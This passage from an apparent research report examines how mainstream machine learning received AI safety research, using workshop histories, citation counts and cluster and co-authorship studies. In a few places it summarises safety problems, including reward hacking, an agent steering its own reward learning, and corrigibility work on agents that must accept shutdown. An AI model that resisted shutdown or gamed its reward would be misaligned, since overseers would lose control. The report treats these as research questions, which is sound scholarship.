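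*AI Safety Gridworlds* supplied eight test environments, each for a different safety problem. In each, the agent sees a reward but not a separate performance score. In one environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent earns the same reward whether it pushes the box somewhere it can be moved back from or into a corner where it gets stuck, but the hidden score penalises the second choice. DeepMind released the code, so others could compare new algorithms in the same environments. The environments are tiny, and an agent that behaves safely in them may not do so elsewhere.

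### Safety workshops at the main conferences

Between 2016 and 2019, safety researchers also set up workshops inside the mainstream conferences.

| Workshop | Conference | Date | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | ICML, New York | 23 June 2016 | Jacob Steinhardt, Tom Dietterich, Percy Liang, Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor, Adrian Weller |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | NIPS, Barcelona | 9 December 2016 | Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Weller, David Duvenaud, Liang |
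| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | ICML, Sydney | 11 August 2017 | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller, Smitha Milli |
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence | NIPS, Long Beach | 9 December 2017 | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, David Krueger, Anca Dragan |
| Safe Machine Learning (SafeML) | ICLR, New Orleans | 6 May 2019 | Victoria Krakovna and others |

The organisers of the first workshop presented safety as a matter of reliability. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked well in the past would keep working on new or hostile inputs, and gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. The topics were robustness, adaptation and monitoring. Two of the six organisers, Critch and Taylor, worked at MIRI.

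The calls moved closer to long-term safety over the next year. For the NIPS edition, Steinhardt added value learning, which includes how a system should act when it is unsure of its own values. *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2017) added reward hacking as a separate topic. This seems to reflect the influence of *Concrete Problems*, but Steinhardt co-wrote that paper, so it is weak evidence that outsiders had taken up the list. The SafeML call, which also listed side effects and safe exploration, is somewhat better evidence.

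Review was light, as at most workshops. For the 2017 ICML edition, papers could be up to four pages, reviewers knew who had written them, and a second deadline fell less than four weeks before the meeting. Authors presented accepted papers as talks or posters.

The 2016 NIPS edition of the workshop featured 29 papers on AI safety, broadly defined, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which co-sponsored it. One of the talks, *Summoning Demons* (Suciu, 2016), was about exploitable bugs in machine learning. Krakovna picked out three papers from the workshop as relevant to long-term safety. One was about programs that repeat catastrophic mistakes because they have forgotten the earlier ones, and another was about the drawbacks of making robots too obedient in a version of the off-switch game.

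The third paper, *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, comes closest to agent theory. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike study an agent that earns reward while it is still learning what the reward is, and so may have an incentive to steer its learning towards a reward that is easy to earn. Both also wrote papers with MIRI researchers, but this paper is about reward learning, so it belongs with the ML-framed conceptual work.

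A year later, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* dealt more openly with long-term problems. In it, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues invited work on learning what people want, on reliability, and on the limits of both AI systems and their users. The last topic, which they called "bounded rationality", gave agent theorists a chance to contribute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scheduled three contributed talks, on changes between training and test data, reinforcement learning with limited supervision, and safer classification. They also listed 12 poster presenters, but this isn't a count of papers, because the list includes the contributed speakers and co-authors may have shared a poster.

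None of those three talks was on agent theory. Leike co-authored *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, but his invited talk was about learning reward functions. Paul Christiano, the first author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, spoke about learning from human feedback.

SafeML has the fullest record. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the workshop's official page, gives one of its aims as bringing together people who worked on near-term and long-term safety. About 100 attended, and Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, sorted the 35 accepted papers by subject:

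| Subject | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Krakovna explains that half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, so the accepted papers were skewed towards that topic without the organisers choosing it. One of the five long-term papers proposed a private market in AI regulation, and the other four were technical.

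None of the 35 was agent theory in the sense used here, but two were closely related to it. In one, Ryan Carey tested quantilizers, an idea from agent theory in which the agent doesn't always take the best-looking option. He used altered versions of two simulated control tasks and a pinball game. In each, the reward the agent saw differed from the one its designer wanted. The quantilizing agent did better on the designer's reward than an ordinary reinforcement learner or a program that imitated a demonstrator.

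Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical paper is about an agent that can hand some decisions to an adviser and could fall into a trap, a situation from which it can never recover. Kosoy proved that the agent's total loss, compared with the best possible behaviour, grows more slowly than the time it spends acting, so its average loss shrinks towards zero. This is a standard kind of guarantee in machine learning theory, so the paper is ML-framed conceptual work, even though few machine learning researchers were asking Kosoy's question.

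The workshops were therefore open to proofs and to people with links to MIRI. The SafeML papers, the contributed talks at Aligned AI and Krakovna's 2016 selection include no agent theory. Krakovna was looking for long-term safety work, so she would probably have mentioned an agent-theory paper if she had seen one. But these sources don't cover the posters at Aligned AI, either ICML edition or most of the 29 papers from Barcelona, so some agent theory may have appeared there.

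### Safety papers at the main conferences since 2019

Safety research is now much more common in the main tracks. According to a count published in 2026, 2,328 (4.2 percent) of the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025 were about AI safety. The yearly number rose from nine in 2019 (0.3 percent of that year's accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3 percent), even though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

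A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and sorted the paper into one of four classes: AI safety (frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper. The people who ran the count published the model's reasoning for every safety paper and warned that the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy.

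The count of nine papers for 2019 is plausible only under a narrow definition. CHAI alone lists four main-track papers at ICLR and ICML that year under value alignment and inverse reinforcement learning. Much of what SafeML accepted in 2019 would probably count as reliability or fairness work here.

Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers. Alignment training follows with 457, many of which probably involve methods descended from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Agent foundations has 27, or 1.2 percent of the safety papers. The model's category may not match what this report calls agent theory, but work of roughly this kind has now appeared in the main tracks.

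The count omits workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and its compilers warn that a large part of safety research appears in those forms. Nineteen of the 24 papers in the comparison set never appeared in the main track of a mainstream conference, so the count would have left them out even if it had gone back to 2014. Because it starts in 2019, it could include only one of the 24, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

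## How many citations did each type of research receive?

At least one ML-framed conceptual paper in the comparison set has thousands of citations, and one empirical paper ranks among the most influential of its conference year. The counts below include no agent theory papers, and too few papers of the other types to give a median or range for any type. The best source from the period is Riedel and Deibel's December 2020 database, but it groups papers by organisation and broad subject, not by research type.

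### The 2020 database

Riedel and Deibel built the database partly to help donors judge organisations by their research. They tried to find every traditionally formatted paper on the safety of transformative AI that 17 organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, and found about 360. The database also has about 570 other items, including older papers, blog posts and work from other organisations, but it covers these less completely.

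Riedel and Deibel collected most of their Google Scholar counts with a plugin for Zotero, a reference manager. When the plugin found nothing, they looked up the count by hand, and they corrected a couple of cases where it had mixed up two papers.

Riedel and Deibel then listed the most cited technical papers of each year and charted each organisation's total citations. They published both as images, without repeating the counts in the text. The totals were so far apart that they added magnified versions of the chart to make the detail visible.

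When several of the 17 organisations had contributed to a paper, Riedel and Deibel divided its citations equally among them. For example, OpenAI and DeepMind would each get half the citations of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, regardless of how much work each did. A university outside the 17 seems to get no share, so a single laboratory could get all the citations of a paper written mostly by university researchers. Riedel and Deibel also credited organisations that were thanked in a paper for funding.

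These totals are only a rough guide to how many citations each type of research received. Riedel and Deibel separate technical work from "meta safety", which covers forecasting, governance and strategy. Their technical category combines decision theory and logical uncertainty with robustness and the training of learning systems. MIRI's total is the closest to a total for agent theory, but it probably also includes citations to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which is framed in terms of machine learning. CHAI's total mixes conceptual and empirical papers.

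The starting date is a bigger problem for MIRI. Of the 55 items on its publication list for 2014 to 2019, 31 are from 2014 and 2015, which the organisation totals don't cover. A few of these still count because Riedel and Deibel date a published paper by its publication rather than its first appearance. They list the Agent Foundations agenda under 2017, when it became a book chapter. But *Corrigibility* and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* had reached their most formal venues by 2015, so MIRI's total should exclude them.

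The totals also leave out forum posts, where much of the theory appeared. The database includes 161 posts from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but Riedel and Deibel note that such posts don't collect citations in Google Scholar. They suggest comments and upvotes as another way to find notable posts.

### Figures for individual papers

The table below draws on a blog post about the paper by Amodei and colleagues, Tom Everitt's profile on the research site SciSpace, and a ranking by the website Paper Digest that includes *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

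| Paper | Type | Figure | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety | ML-framed conceptual | 3,661 citations | Google Scholar, quoted in the blog post | August 2025 or earlier |
| Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling | ML-framed conceptual | 379 citations | SciSpace | Undated |
| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | Empirical | 15th most influential paper of NeurIPS 2017 | Paper Digest | March 2026 |

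The three figures can't be compared because the first two come from different indexes, probably at different times, and the third is a rank. The SciSpace figure is also doubtful. The same profile lists only 126 total citations for Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, which is fewer than it lists for this paper alone. It also lists his h-index as 13, which means that 13 of his papers have at least 13 citations each, or at least 169 in total.

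A mean would be misleading because *Concrete Problems* alone received 3,661 citations. That would bring the mean for the eight conceptual papers to about 458 even if the other seven had none. If those seven had 100 citations each, the mean would be 545 and the median would be 100. The agent-theory papers would then need 4,361 citations between them to match that mean, even though a typical conceptual paper would have only 100.

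### Adjusting for age

The agent-theory papers' head start matters less as time passes. If each paper came out in the middle of its listed year, the agent-theory papers were on average about 4.8 years old at the end of 2020, and the empirical papers were about 2.6. If both groups were cited at the same yearly rate, the agent-theory papers would have averaged about 80 percent more citations by then. By October 2026 the average ages were about 10.5 and 8.4 years, and that advantage would have shrunk to about 25 percent.

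The usual way to correct for a paper's age is to divide its citations by the years since its release. Amodei and colleagues posted *Concrete Problems* on 21 June 2016, so 3,661 citations by the end of August 2025 would be about 400 a year. The rate would be somewhat higher if the blogger had looked up the count earlier.

Citations per year have to be counted from the release of a paper's first version. Under Riedel and Deibel's dating rule, the Agent Foundations agenda was about three years old in December 2020, but it had been public for about six. Using their date would roughly double its citations per year. They warn about this problem and give *Cheating Death in Damascus* as an example.

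Dividing by age also assumes that citations arrive at a steady rate, which is unlikely in a growing field. Suppose the number of papers that might cite safety research doubles every year, and two equally appealing papers come out two years apart. The older one gets 10 citations in its first year, then 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, for a total of 630. The newer one gets 40, 80, 160 and 320 over the last four of those years, for a total of 600. The older paper averages 105 citations a year and the newer one 150.

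Raw totals favour agent theory because its papers are older, while yearly averages could disadvantage it because it had few readers at first. A fairer test would compare the citations each paper received in the same calendar year, after all of them had been published. Riedel and Deibel recorded only running totals, so their data can't be used for this comparison.

### The human-preferences paper after 2022

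*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* probably owes much of its present standing to language models. Christiano posted the first version on 12 June 2017, and its main results were on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both released in 2022, with people comparing written answers instead of video clips.

Other companies adopted similar training, and the 2017 paper became a standard reference for it. Researchers trying to make a chatbot more helpful might now cite it even if they have no interest in AI safety. Its citation rank in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of how much attention machine learning researchers paid to safety experiments in 2019.

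The same boom probably increased citations to other papers in the set, such as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* and the Atari paper. The median would remove much of the effect of one very highly cited paper, but three of the eight empirical papers are about learning from human preferences. If the boom moved even one of them from the lower half of the group to the upper half, the median would probably rise too. *Scalable Agent Alignment* could also have gained citations from the boom, so the conceptual group isn't a clean baseline either.

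It is still unclear whether empirical papers were already cited more than agent theory papers before the boom. The wide differences between organisations in Riedel and Deibel's chart date from 2020, so ChatGPT can't have caused them. But they could reflect the number of papers each organisation produced, or a few very highly cited papers, as easily as a preference for experiments.

Riedel and Deibel's spreadsheet would be the best source. Judging by date, 22 of the 24 papers fall within its main period, and its citation counts are from December 2020, before the language model boom. Subtracting them from current Google Scholar counts would show roughly how many citations each paper has gained since. If the empirical papers already had a higher median then, after allowing for age, the boom could have widened the gap but not created it. Most of any gap today would be recent if the medians were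 close.

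## How many of those citations came from mainstream machine learning?

Two well-known reinforcement learning papers from 2017 cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and none of the other 23 comparison papers. One of the two shares a co-author with safety papers in the set, so only the other citation is clearly from outside the safety field. This is far too little evidence to estimate how much of any paper's audience was mainstream, but anyone with a good citation index could calculate it.

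Total citation counts don't show how many citations came from mainstream machine learning, because they include citations from several groups. Safety researchers cite one another, and a survey such as *AI Alignment* (2023) would almost certainly cite *Concrete Problems*. Philosophers cite safety papers when they write about machine ethics, and lawyers cite them when they write about liability. A paper could collect thousands of these citations even if most people at NeurIPS ignored it.

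### How to calculate the mainstream share

A citation counts as mainstream if the citing paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR and shares no authors with any of the 24 comparison papers. A safety paper's mainstream share is its mainstream citations divided by its total citations, with both counts taken from the same index on the same date.

1. Collect the citing papers. Semantic Scholar suits this better than Google Scholar because it releases its data. If the safety paper has several versions, as *Corrigibility* does, collect the citations to all of them.
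2. Merge duplicates. The index may hold a preprint and a conference version of the same citing paper. Keep one record, with the more formal venue.
3. Match the venues. An index may list NeurIPS under several names, including "Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems". Leave out workshops, and check the preprints against each conference's own list of accepted papers, in case the index missed an acceptance.
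4. Remove every paper with an author from the comparison set.
5. Count what is left, and divide by the total from step 2.

The numbers below are invented.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Records of citing papers | 430 | 108 |
| After merging duplicates | 400 | 100 |
| In a mainstream main track | 52 | 57 |
| After removing comparison-set authors | 40 | 50 |
| Mainstream share | 10% | 50% |

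Paper A has four times as many citations as Paper B but fewer from mainstream machine learning. The share of citations that are mainstream is useful only alongside the total number, because a paper with five citations, three of them from NeurIPS papers, has a mainstream share of 60 percent despite having very few readers.

Mistakes in step 3 could easily change the result. Suppose ICML had accepted another 20 of the papers citing Paper A, all by people outside the comparison set, but the index still listed them as preprints. Paper A would really have 60 mainstream citations, which is more than Paper B, and a share of 15 percent.

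It is also unclear what share would count as low. Even a paper with no connection to safety would have a share well below 100 percent, because some of its citations would come from journals, workshops, other conferences and unpublished preprints. A fair test would be to calculate the same share for some ordinary machine learning papers from the same years.

The choice of three conferences also affects the mainstream share. Much research on language models appears at language-processing conferences such as ACL and EMNLP, and much research on robots appears at robotics conferences. Both groups of researchers have reason to cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, so its mainstream share would understate how many researchers outside safety used it. The effect is smaller for agent theory, because it contains much less that those fields could use.

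### Why authors have to be sorted by person

DeepMind and OpenAI employed safety researchers alongside many more people who worked on games, robots and language. If a DeepMind researcher who had never worked on safety cited *Safely Interruptible Agents* in an ICML paper, the mainstream share should count that citation. Excluding everyone at the two companies would discard it, along with a good part of mainstream machine learning, but including everyone would count safety teams' citations of their own earlier work as mainstream.

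Sorting by person can still give odd results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, is a very mainstream machine learning paper, published at NeurIPS. But John Schulman co-wrote both this paper and *Concrete Problems*, and one such author in a long list is enough to exclude a paper, so none of its citations can count as mainstream.

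This strictness probably lowers the share most for the empirical papers, because several of their authors later wrote influential papers about language models. Publishing the share both with and without step 4 would be sensible. A large difference would mean that many of a paper's mainstream citations came from a small group of people.

The author test also misses looser ties. Stanford researchers thank Jacob Steinhardt, another author of *Concrete Problems*, for feedback on *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large general-purpose models. If his comments had led them to cite a safety paper, the citation would pass the author test but fail the venue test, because it would appear in a report.

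### A spot check of three reference lists

Calculating the share for even four papers, such as *Corrigibility*, *Logical Induction*, *Concrete Problems* and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, would mean checking thousands of records. A much cruder approach is to check which of the 24 papers appear in a few reference lists.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to train a program with reinforcement learning while keeping some measure of harm below a fixed limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning lets a program try anything that might raise its reward, which is a problem if the program controls a factory robot and people work nearby. Achiam and colleagues wanted the limit to hold throughout training, not just at the end. In one test, a simulated robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower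 safe zone.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) inferred a reward from expert demonstrations, aiming for one that would still work after the robot's surroundings or body changed. They learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A robot trained on the learned reward found a new way to crawl forwards, while one trained to copy the expert made no progress.

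The third paper, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, appeared at a workshop in January 2026 and is much closer to agent theory. It offers a formal solution to the shutdown problem, using proofs about idealized agents, and includes no experiments on language models.

| Citing paper | Venue | Comparison-set papers cited | Mainstream citation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | ICML 2017 | *Concrete Problems* | No: Pieter Abbeel also co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* |
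| Fu and colleagues | ICLR 2018 | *Concrete Problems* | Yes |
| Nayebi | AAAI-26 workshop | *Corrigibility*, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, *The Off-Switch Game*, *AI Safety via Debate*, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, *Penalizing Side Effects*, *Supervising Strong Learners* | No: workshop |

The only mainstream citation in the table comes from a paper with some ties to the AI safety field. The year before, Sergey Levine had written a paper with Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*. The reward-learning paper's three authors were also all at Berkeley, where CHAI is based, so excluding people by institution could have removed this citation as well.

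Both 2017 lists lack agent theory, but they also lack papers much closer to their subjects. Fu and colleagues don't cite *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, although it is about the same general problem and came from the same university. They also leave out *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which had been public for about four months. Abbeel didn't cite his own paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Reference lists in machine learning are short (25 and 27 entries here), and most entries are about the algorithms.

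Only ten of the 24 comparison papers appeared before 2017. Six were on agent theory, four were conceptual papers framed in terms of machine learning, and none were empirical, so a check of papers from 2017 can't compare agent theory with experiments. That comparison would require reading main-track papers from 2020 or later.

Nayebi cites seven papers from the set, including at least one of each type, but not *Concrete Problems*. Someone writing about corrigibility would naturally cite *Corrigibility*, so this is poor evidence of wider interest. Nayebi works in Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, but the paper appeared at a workshop, so a researcher in such a department can take up agent theory without adding to its mainstream share.

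This is only a spot check. All three papers deal with safe behaviour or learning what people want, so they were more likely than most to cite safety research. In a random sample of ICML 2017 papers, probably few would cite any of the 24.

Even these lists contain mistakes that could cause indexing errors. Fu and colleagues cite a well-known paper from 2000 as "Algorithms for reinforcement learning", leaving out "inverse" before "reinforcement". Nayebi gives Stuart Armstrong's initial as M in the entry for *Safely Interruptible Agents*, and lists *The Off-Switch Game* as a workshop paper, although a fuller version appeared at IJCAI. An index that matches titles loosely would probably still identify the paper with the wrong initial, but it might match the shortened title to a different paper.

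A paper can also influence later work through papers outside the set. *CSPO* (2026), a preprint on safe reinforcement learning, cites *Constrained Policy Optimization* and a 2019 benchmark for safe exploration that Dario Amodei co-wrote. Neither citation adds to the count for *Concrete Problems*, even though Amodei was its first author and *Constrained Policy Optimization* cites it.

### Background and method citations

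Every citation has equal weight in the mainstream share, whatever its purpose. Some are background citations, which support a general remark about why a problem matters or what others have done. Others are method citations, which refer to something the researcher uses, such as an algorithm, a definition or a test environment.

Fu and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* in their introduction to support the point that a carelessly chosen reward can lead to unintended behaviour. Their algorithm, proofs and experiments would be the same without the citation.

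They depend much more on a 2016 paper by Chelsea Finn, Christiano, Abbeel and Levine. It connects inverse reinforcement learning with a technique in which one neural network produces examples and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Here, the discriminator has to tell an expert's behaviour from that of the program in training. It estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert as

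e^f / (e^f + π),

where *f* is a learned score and *π* is the probability that the program would have behaved that way itself. If the two terms are equal, the discriminator can't tell who was responsible and gives a probability of 50 percent. As training goes on, the program gets better at passing for the expert and the scores come to reflect what the expert was trying to achieve.

Finn and her co-authors had worked out the method only in theory, for whole sequences of behaviour. When Fu and colleagues tried it, it failed on all but the simplest of their standard imitation tasks, so they scored single steps instead. They also split the score into two parts to separate the reward from the effects of a particular environment. Their citation is a method citation to a theoretical paper, and they could not have written their own paper in the same form without that earlier work.

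Achiam and colleagues also cite *Concrete Problems* as background. They mention it once, to support the statement that safe exploration is important, next to a 2012 paper by Teodor Moldovan and Abbeel that already had "safe exploration" in its title. Their algorithm builds on trust region policy optimization, which improves a program in small steps to limit the damage from any single update. Schulman was the first author of the paper that introduced this method, and Fu and colleagues used it to train their simulated robots.

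Both teams therefore used methods from people who had helped write *Concrete Problems*, but cited the safety agenda only in passing. With two papers, this could easily be chance. But it would not be surprising if it were common, because a list of open problems gives other researchers a reason to work on them but usually no algorithm for doing so.

Papers on agent theory can also be cited for their methods. Nayebi takes the formal definition of success directly from *Corrigibility*, which lists five requirements. The agent must accept shutdown, not resist it, not cause it, make sure that any new agents it builds accept it too, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

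Nayebi then adapts a recent version of *The Off-Switch Game* in which neither the human nor the machine can see everything. Nayebi also lets the machine send messages to the human and gives it five goals: to defer to the human, keep the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. The weights on these goals are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer. In a single round, the best policy is always to wait for approval. A longer version of the proof covers many rounds and the building of new agents.

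*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* has a smaller role in the same paper. Nayebi mentions it as an example of training that combines every norm into a single score, the approach the five goals are meant to replace. So here Nayebi cites the agent-theory paper for its method and the empirical paper as background. Nayebi says the framework isn't ready to use on current language models.

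Some citations fit neither category. Nayebi also proves that no oversight scheme of a certain broad kind can guarantee safety over an unlimited time, and gives as examples debate and amplification, the subjects of two papers in the comparison set. The result applies to both schemes, but the proof doesn't use them. Semantic Scholar's automatic labels for background, method and comparison would probably handle the clear cases well enough, but someone would need to check a sample by hand before relying on them.

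### CSET's map of safety research

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a map that groups scientific papers into clusters by how they cite one another. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched this map for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

They began with keywords for each area and found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers used one of the keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped any in which fewer than 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

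| Area | Clusters | Papers | Most-cited works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Two papers on adversarial examples, 2014 and 2015 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | A paper on visualising image-recognition networks, 2014 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | A survey of robots that learn from demonstrations, 2009 |

CSET's map had more than 1.9 million papers in clusters that were mostly about AI, and these eight clusters held about 0.8 percent of them. Even that share includes work with little connection to safety. Toner and Acharya thought much of the reward-learning research had other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users. Their estimates of relevance are rough, and for one reward-learning cluster they give 81 percent in one table and 56 percent in another.

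The most-cited work on reward learning was the 2009 survey, followed by papers on inverse reinforcement learning from 2004 and 2000. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* wasn't in the top three. This fits the idea that it became a standard reference later, because Toner and Acharya used a version of the map from before August 2021, which predates ChatGPT. The paper could also have been in a different cluster, since Toner and Acharya warn that reward-learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning may be grouped with that subject instead.

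Toner and Acharya found *Concrete Problems* outside the eight clusters, in a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, superintelligence and related philosophy. It was the second most cited work there, behind Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Toner and Acharya estimated that 41 percent of the cluster was relevant to safety, including a small amount of technical research.

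Amodei and his co-authors wrote *Concrete Problems* for machine learning researchers, but the study grouped it with books about the singularity based on its citation links. This would make sense if most of the papers citing it were general discussions of AI risk. But the study put each paper in only one cluster, so *Concrete Problems* could have had nearly as strong links to reinforcement learning. Even if only a small share of its citations were mainstream, there could still be hundreds of them.

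The map is much less informative about agent theory, because Toner and Acharya weren't looking for it. Their keywords include "corrigibility" and "superintelligence" but not "decision theory" or "logical uncertainty". Agent theory was also too small to show up as its own cluster. The smallest of the eight clusters had 435 papers, and all 55 items on MIRI's publication list for 2014 to 2019 would have made up only 13 percent of it. The lack of an agent theory cluster is therefore not evidence about who was reading it.

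### The study of 6,442 papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check each match. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

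A network of 4,564 people links authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the data. In it, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Of the collaborations involving safety researchers, 73.5 percent were within safety, and of those involving ethics researchers, 68.2 percent were within ethics.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a collaboration between the two fields counts against each field separately but only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, these percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591 collaborations, or 83.1 percent, are within a single field.

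The arithmetic works only if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two. But Roytburg and Miller classified 51 percent of the people in the network as having published on both subjects. They must have left these people out of the calculation or assigned each of them to one side. The headline figure therefore makes the two fields look more separate than the full network would.

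Other measurements also suggest a real but modest divide. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random. They also found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the fields, which they describe as fragile. The figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, whatever their subject.

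None of this measures how mainstream researchers received the theory published from 2014 to 2019. The data start in 2020, and a co-authorship network doesn't record citations, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. A researcher could cite *Logical Induction* in every paper and have no co-authorship link to the people who wrote it. The labels also distinguish only safety from ethics, so a theorem about idealized agents and an experiment on a language model would both count as safety.

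The filtering is also a problem, because Roytburg and Miller removed the 95,887 papers that weren't about safety or ethics, and most of the mainstream researchers whose interest is in question would have written some of those.

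## How much does the answer depend on which papers count as safety research?

Changing which papers count as safety research could make the citation gap between experimental work and agent theory several times wider. For example, machine learning researchers heavily cite research on fooling image-recognition systems, which is mostly experimental, but people disagree about whether it belongs to AI safety. Riedel and Deibel warn that borderline papers like these "have wider audiences and can dominate the citation counts".

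None of the eight empirical papers in the comparison set is mainly about robustness, interpretability or verification, although adversarial examples were the most common subject at the SafeML workshop. Someone else could reasonably have picked eight different experiments and found a very different gap.

### Choosing papers by motivation

Riedel and Deibel leave out a paper if researchers would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI. A paper doesn't have to mention transformative AI to be included, because they also wanted to find people at institutions where the subject would seem too strange. They generally include work on the foundations of decision theory and exclude work on the safety of self-driving cars.

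The rule probably lowers the average citation count for experiments, because it tends to remove papers that machine learning researchers would have wanted anyway and are therefore likely to cite. Agent theory loses fewer papers, since few people outside the safety field would have written them. But Riedel and Deibel also lean towards including speculative papers, which could lower the average for theory by adding work that hardly anyone cites.

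Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, commented on Riedel and Deibel's post on 22 and 23 December 2020, objecting to the results. His main example was a pair of 2019 papers with Dan Hendrycks as first author. *Common Corruptions and Perturbations* introduces a benchmark that measures how well image classifiers handle blur, noise, snow and similar damage. *AugMix* introduces a training method that improves their performance on damaged images, and its experiments use that benchmark.

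The database included *AugMix* but not the benchmark paper, which had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. Steinhardt's explanation was that *AugMix* had co-authors from DeepMind, one of the 17 organisations in the database.

Steinhardt thought this bias fell hardest on junior doctoral students. He said Hendrycks and Aditi Raghunathan would be at or near the top in most years if all their safety-relevant work were included, though he admitted he was biased. He also wanted the database to include verification papers from Zico Kolter's group. Verification here means proving that no small change to an input can change a network's answer. One of the papers, by Eric Wong, calculates limits on a network's possible outputs for any slightly altered input. Another, by Jeremy Cohen, has the network classify many noisy copies of an input and uses the most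 common answer. The database already had a verification paper by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Percy Liang, so he saw no clear reason to leave these out.

Riedel replied that the database favoured safety organisations, not large ones, and that it covered small ones especially well because they tended to answer his emails. He called Hendrycks's papers very borderline and thought they would have appeared even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. He provisionally added the papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen, but guessed that they would be removed in the next year's review.

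Steinhardt replied that, to be consistent, Riedel would also have to drop about half of DeepMind's papers, since they covered almost identical topics and some followed up Wong's work. He thought most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers would fail Riedel's test, and that judging motivation could amount to trusting an organisation's brand. Riedel said he would drop most of those DeepMind papers too. He explained that by "motivation" he meant whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, not whether an author was altruistic.

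Steinhardt then asked Riedel to imagine a small group at MIRI that worked on verification and got little attention from academics. He suspected that the database would reliably include its papers. In reality, verification had become a busy academic subject because early papers by Wong and Kolter, and by Raghunathan and her co-authors, showed promising ways forward. Steinhardt thought this was strictly better than the imaginary case, so he saw little sense in a rule that would include the work only if academics neglected it.

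Riedel answered that the imaginary MIRI papers shouldn't be included either. He conceded that they might be, partly because MIRI would spell out the connection to transformative AI and a non-expert like him could see it. When he found inconsistencies, he would lean heavily towards including none of the papers, which was the only feasible choice for a side project. He was open to including less directly relevant papers if they were notable enough, but said he couldn't judge notability himself. A citation count wouldn't be enough, because he would need to know that safety papers cited the work.

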